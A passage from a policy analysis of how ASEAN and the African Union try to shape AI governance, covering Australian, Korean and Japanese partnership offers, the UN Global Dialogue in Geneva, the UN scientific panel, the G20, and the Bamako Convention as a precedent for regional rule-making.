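A law that Australia plans to put before its parliament in early 2027 could still make the package useful. The law would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls throughout development. If it passes, Australian regulators may see evidence that no ASEAN government could obtain by itself. Before Australian officials settle the confidentiality rules, ASEAN should therefore ask for permission to receive the evaluations, or at least summaries. Australia would benefit because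 companies would follow standards like its own across a larger area.

South Korea's president also proposed an AI partnership in Manila on 16 November, according to *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (2026), from the Korean government's website. World Trade Scanner's *US and ASEAN Launch Inaugural AI Ministerial to Deepen Regional Technology Cooperation* reports that officials at the first US-ASEAN ministerial meeting on AI discussed how an American programme to promote AI exports could support ASEAN members' AI policies. Policy advice from such a programme is likely to favour exports.

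According to the published terms, most of this cooperation supports AI adoption. Only Japan's statement names specific safety programmes, and outsiders cannot tell how much money those programmes will receive.

ASEAN could use the competition between its partners to change this. Australia, South Korea and Japan all presented AI plans within two days, and ASEAN's digital ministers approve yearly work plans with most of the major partners. In January 2027 the ministers could make the same request of every partner, asking each to lend a specialist to ASEAN AI Safe and to provide the safety test results that its institutes or companies are free to share. A partner that refused would look less generous than its rivals. ASEAN's members would have to agree to make the request, but they would need no new legal power.

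### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that the Dialogue can still set the agenda and develop shared expectations of how states should behave. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

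African officials and experts prepared together for the Geneva meeting. UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes a consultation that aimed to send "concrete policy messages" to Geneva and produced an Addis Ababa Declaration. The UN's economic commissions for Africa and Western Asia organised the consultation, and an AU Commission director spoke at its close. The AU's Peace and Security Council had separately requested a common position, which was still unfinished three months before the Geneva meeting.

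A European Commission official spoke in Geneva "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Neither the AU nor ASEAN appears to have made an equivalent joint statement. Teo presented Singapore's own position, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

African and Southeast Asian governments shared a statement with the rest of the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that includes all the ASEAN members and all the African members of the UN. Uruguay's delegation delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

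That statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Uruguay's own national statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. A government that joins a group of this size gains influence but may have to leave out what its partners dispute. A regional organisation with 11 or 55 members should have to leave out less than a coalition of 130.

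The clearest common theme at the UN meeting was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. EJIL: Talk! found that national statements contained very little about where governments could prevent AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The emphasis on access suits countries that want more AI, and regional delegations could extend it to safety. For example, if a developer offers a model to African hospitals, access could include the results of its safety tests and a way to report failures. Developing countries could ask for this without giving up their main demand.

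It is hard to find a sentence in the co-chairs' summary that either the AU or ASEAN changed. The summary lists the need to bridge AI divides and build capacity among the recurring themes. African governments wanted this, but so many other countries did too that neither the AU nor ASEAN can claim much credit. Influence is also harder to trace in a chairs' summary than in a negotiated text, where readers can compare drafts and see who proposed a clause. The next session, in New York in May 2027, would be a better test of regional influence if a region published one specific request beforehand, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents, and then checked whether it appeared in the outcome.

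### The scientific panel and the G20

The UN resolution that created the dialogue also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to publish a yearly summary of evidence on AI and present it to the dialogue. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, over US objections. Developing countries can therefore win a vote on AI institutions against the United States, which has the strongest AI developers, at least when the result requires nothing of those developers.

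Members of the panel include Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda. Experts serve in a personal capacity, so neither speaks for a regional organisation, but ASEAN and the AU can still supply evidence. If African researchers found that a model's safeguards failed in Hausa, the AU could send the results to the whole panel. A finding in the panel's report would influence a developer more than a letter from the AU.

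The AU is a member of the G20, alongside the United States and China. In November 2025, G20 leaders meeting in Johannesburg backed an "AI for Africa" initiative on computing power, skills and data. This is the best example of an African priority being included in a global text on AI. But South Africa chaired the G20 that year and led the drafting, so the AU's membership may have made little difference. The United States boycotted the summit, and the initiative concerns access and places no requirements on frontier developers.

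The United States took over the G20 chair in December 2025 and said it would not invite South Africa to its meetings. If it keeps to that, the AU will be the only African member at the leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. It will then matter a great deal whether the AU has filled the posts in its small G20 unit and agreed on what to ask for.

### Rule-takers or rule-makers?

In Anu Bradford's account of three "digital empires", the United States relies on private companies, China combines state direction with industrial capacity, and Europe relies mostly on regulation. On this view, African and Southeast Asian countries mainly choose whose rules to follow. For example, a Kenyan company that sells to Europeans follows European data law, and a ministry that buys an American cloud service accepts much of the supplier's contract.

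Much of the evidence supports Bradford's argument. Vietnam's AI law resembles Europe's, and no regional organisation appears to have changed how a frontier model is built. Okolo and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act, competition between the United States and China, and international AI safety summits have influenced African policy.

Spiniello finds that picture incomplete. Spiniello accepts that control over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated, but places the AU's AI strategy in a wider set of African texts that includes the Malabo Convention, a data policy framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. Spiniello claims that African governments could use these texts to influence global rules, but not that the texts make Africa a fourth empire.

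African governments have helped shape global rules before, on trade in toxic waste. The Basel Convention of 1989 regulated international trade in hazardous waste without banning it. African governments wanted a ban, and in 1991 they adopted the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of such waste into Africa. They also joined other developing countries in pressing for a wider rule. In 1995 the members of the Basel Convention agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones, although the ban took effect only in 2019.

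The Bamako Convention regulated what entered Africa, not how foreign factories made their products. A rule against using untested AI agents in African banks would work the same way. On hazardous waste, African governments also had a single, clear demand, whereas the AU's AI strategy has fifteen action areas. The AI rule would be harder to enforce, because a port official can inspect a drum of chemicals, but a banking regulator would need specialists to judge a developer's safety test.

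At a Jakarta conference in June, Teo argued for a more modest aim than either side of this debate, which is that countries should be able to govern AI and choose their partners. Teo warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", since most countries cannot realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications. Singapore follows this approach with SEA-LION, an open model trained on Southeast Asian languages. Users have downloaded it more than 200,000 times. A country can build or adapt a local model for some services and still buy frontier AI for others. It would still have to accept other people's rules on how frontier models are trained, but it would have a real alternative when negotiating contracts.

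Both descriptions can therefore be true of the same country. So far the AU and ASEAN have mostly followed AI rules set by others, and Spiniello's argument describes their potential more accurately than their record.

### Members with rival partners

A regional position is harder to reach when members depend on rival powers. In January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers approved work plans with China, Russia and the United States in a single statement. They could do this because the plans were separate, so no member had to choose between the three powers. Members might have to choose if ASEAN made a joint rule on which AI models are safe enough for a power grid.

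In July 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time, because Cambodia, then the chair and close to China, would not accept wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted. Any member could block a joint text on AI in the same way to please a large investor.

Outside governments also attach conditions directly. In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised to consult Washington before making digital trade agreements with other countries if those agreements might harm essential American interests. Malaysia signed it on the same day that ASEAN leaders adopted their AI safety declaration in Kuala Lumpur. It could be unclear whether such a promise applied to a future protocol on AI incidents.

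African governments have similarly mixed ties. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, while Kenya joined the American-led network of AI safety institutes. A single member cannot block an AU decision, but a rule that the largest economies opposed would have little effect on developers.

Rivalry between major powers can also help ASEAN. Australia and Japan both signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in the same week they offered ASEAN new partnerships, and they are probably interested in the region partly because they want to limit China's influence. If ASEAN sided firmly with one power, the other would have less reason to make offers.

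The easiest rules to agree on would treat suppliers from every country alike. A ban on Chinese or American models would divide ASEAN at once, but a duty to report serious failures within 72 hours would apply equally to a Chinese model in Phnom Penh and an American one in Manila. Cambodia and the Philippines could both accept that duty without siding with China or the United States.
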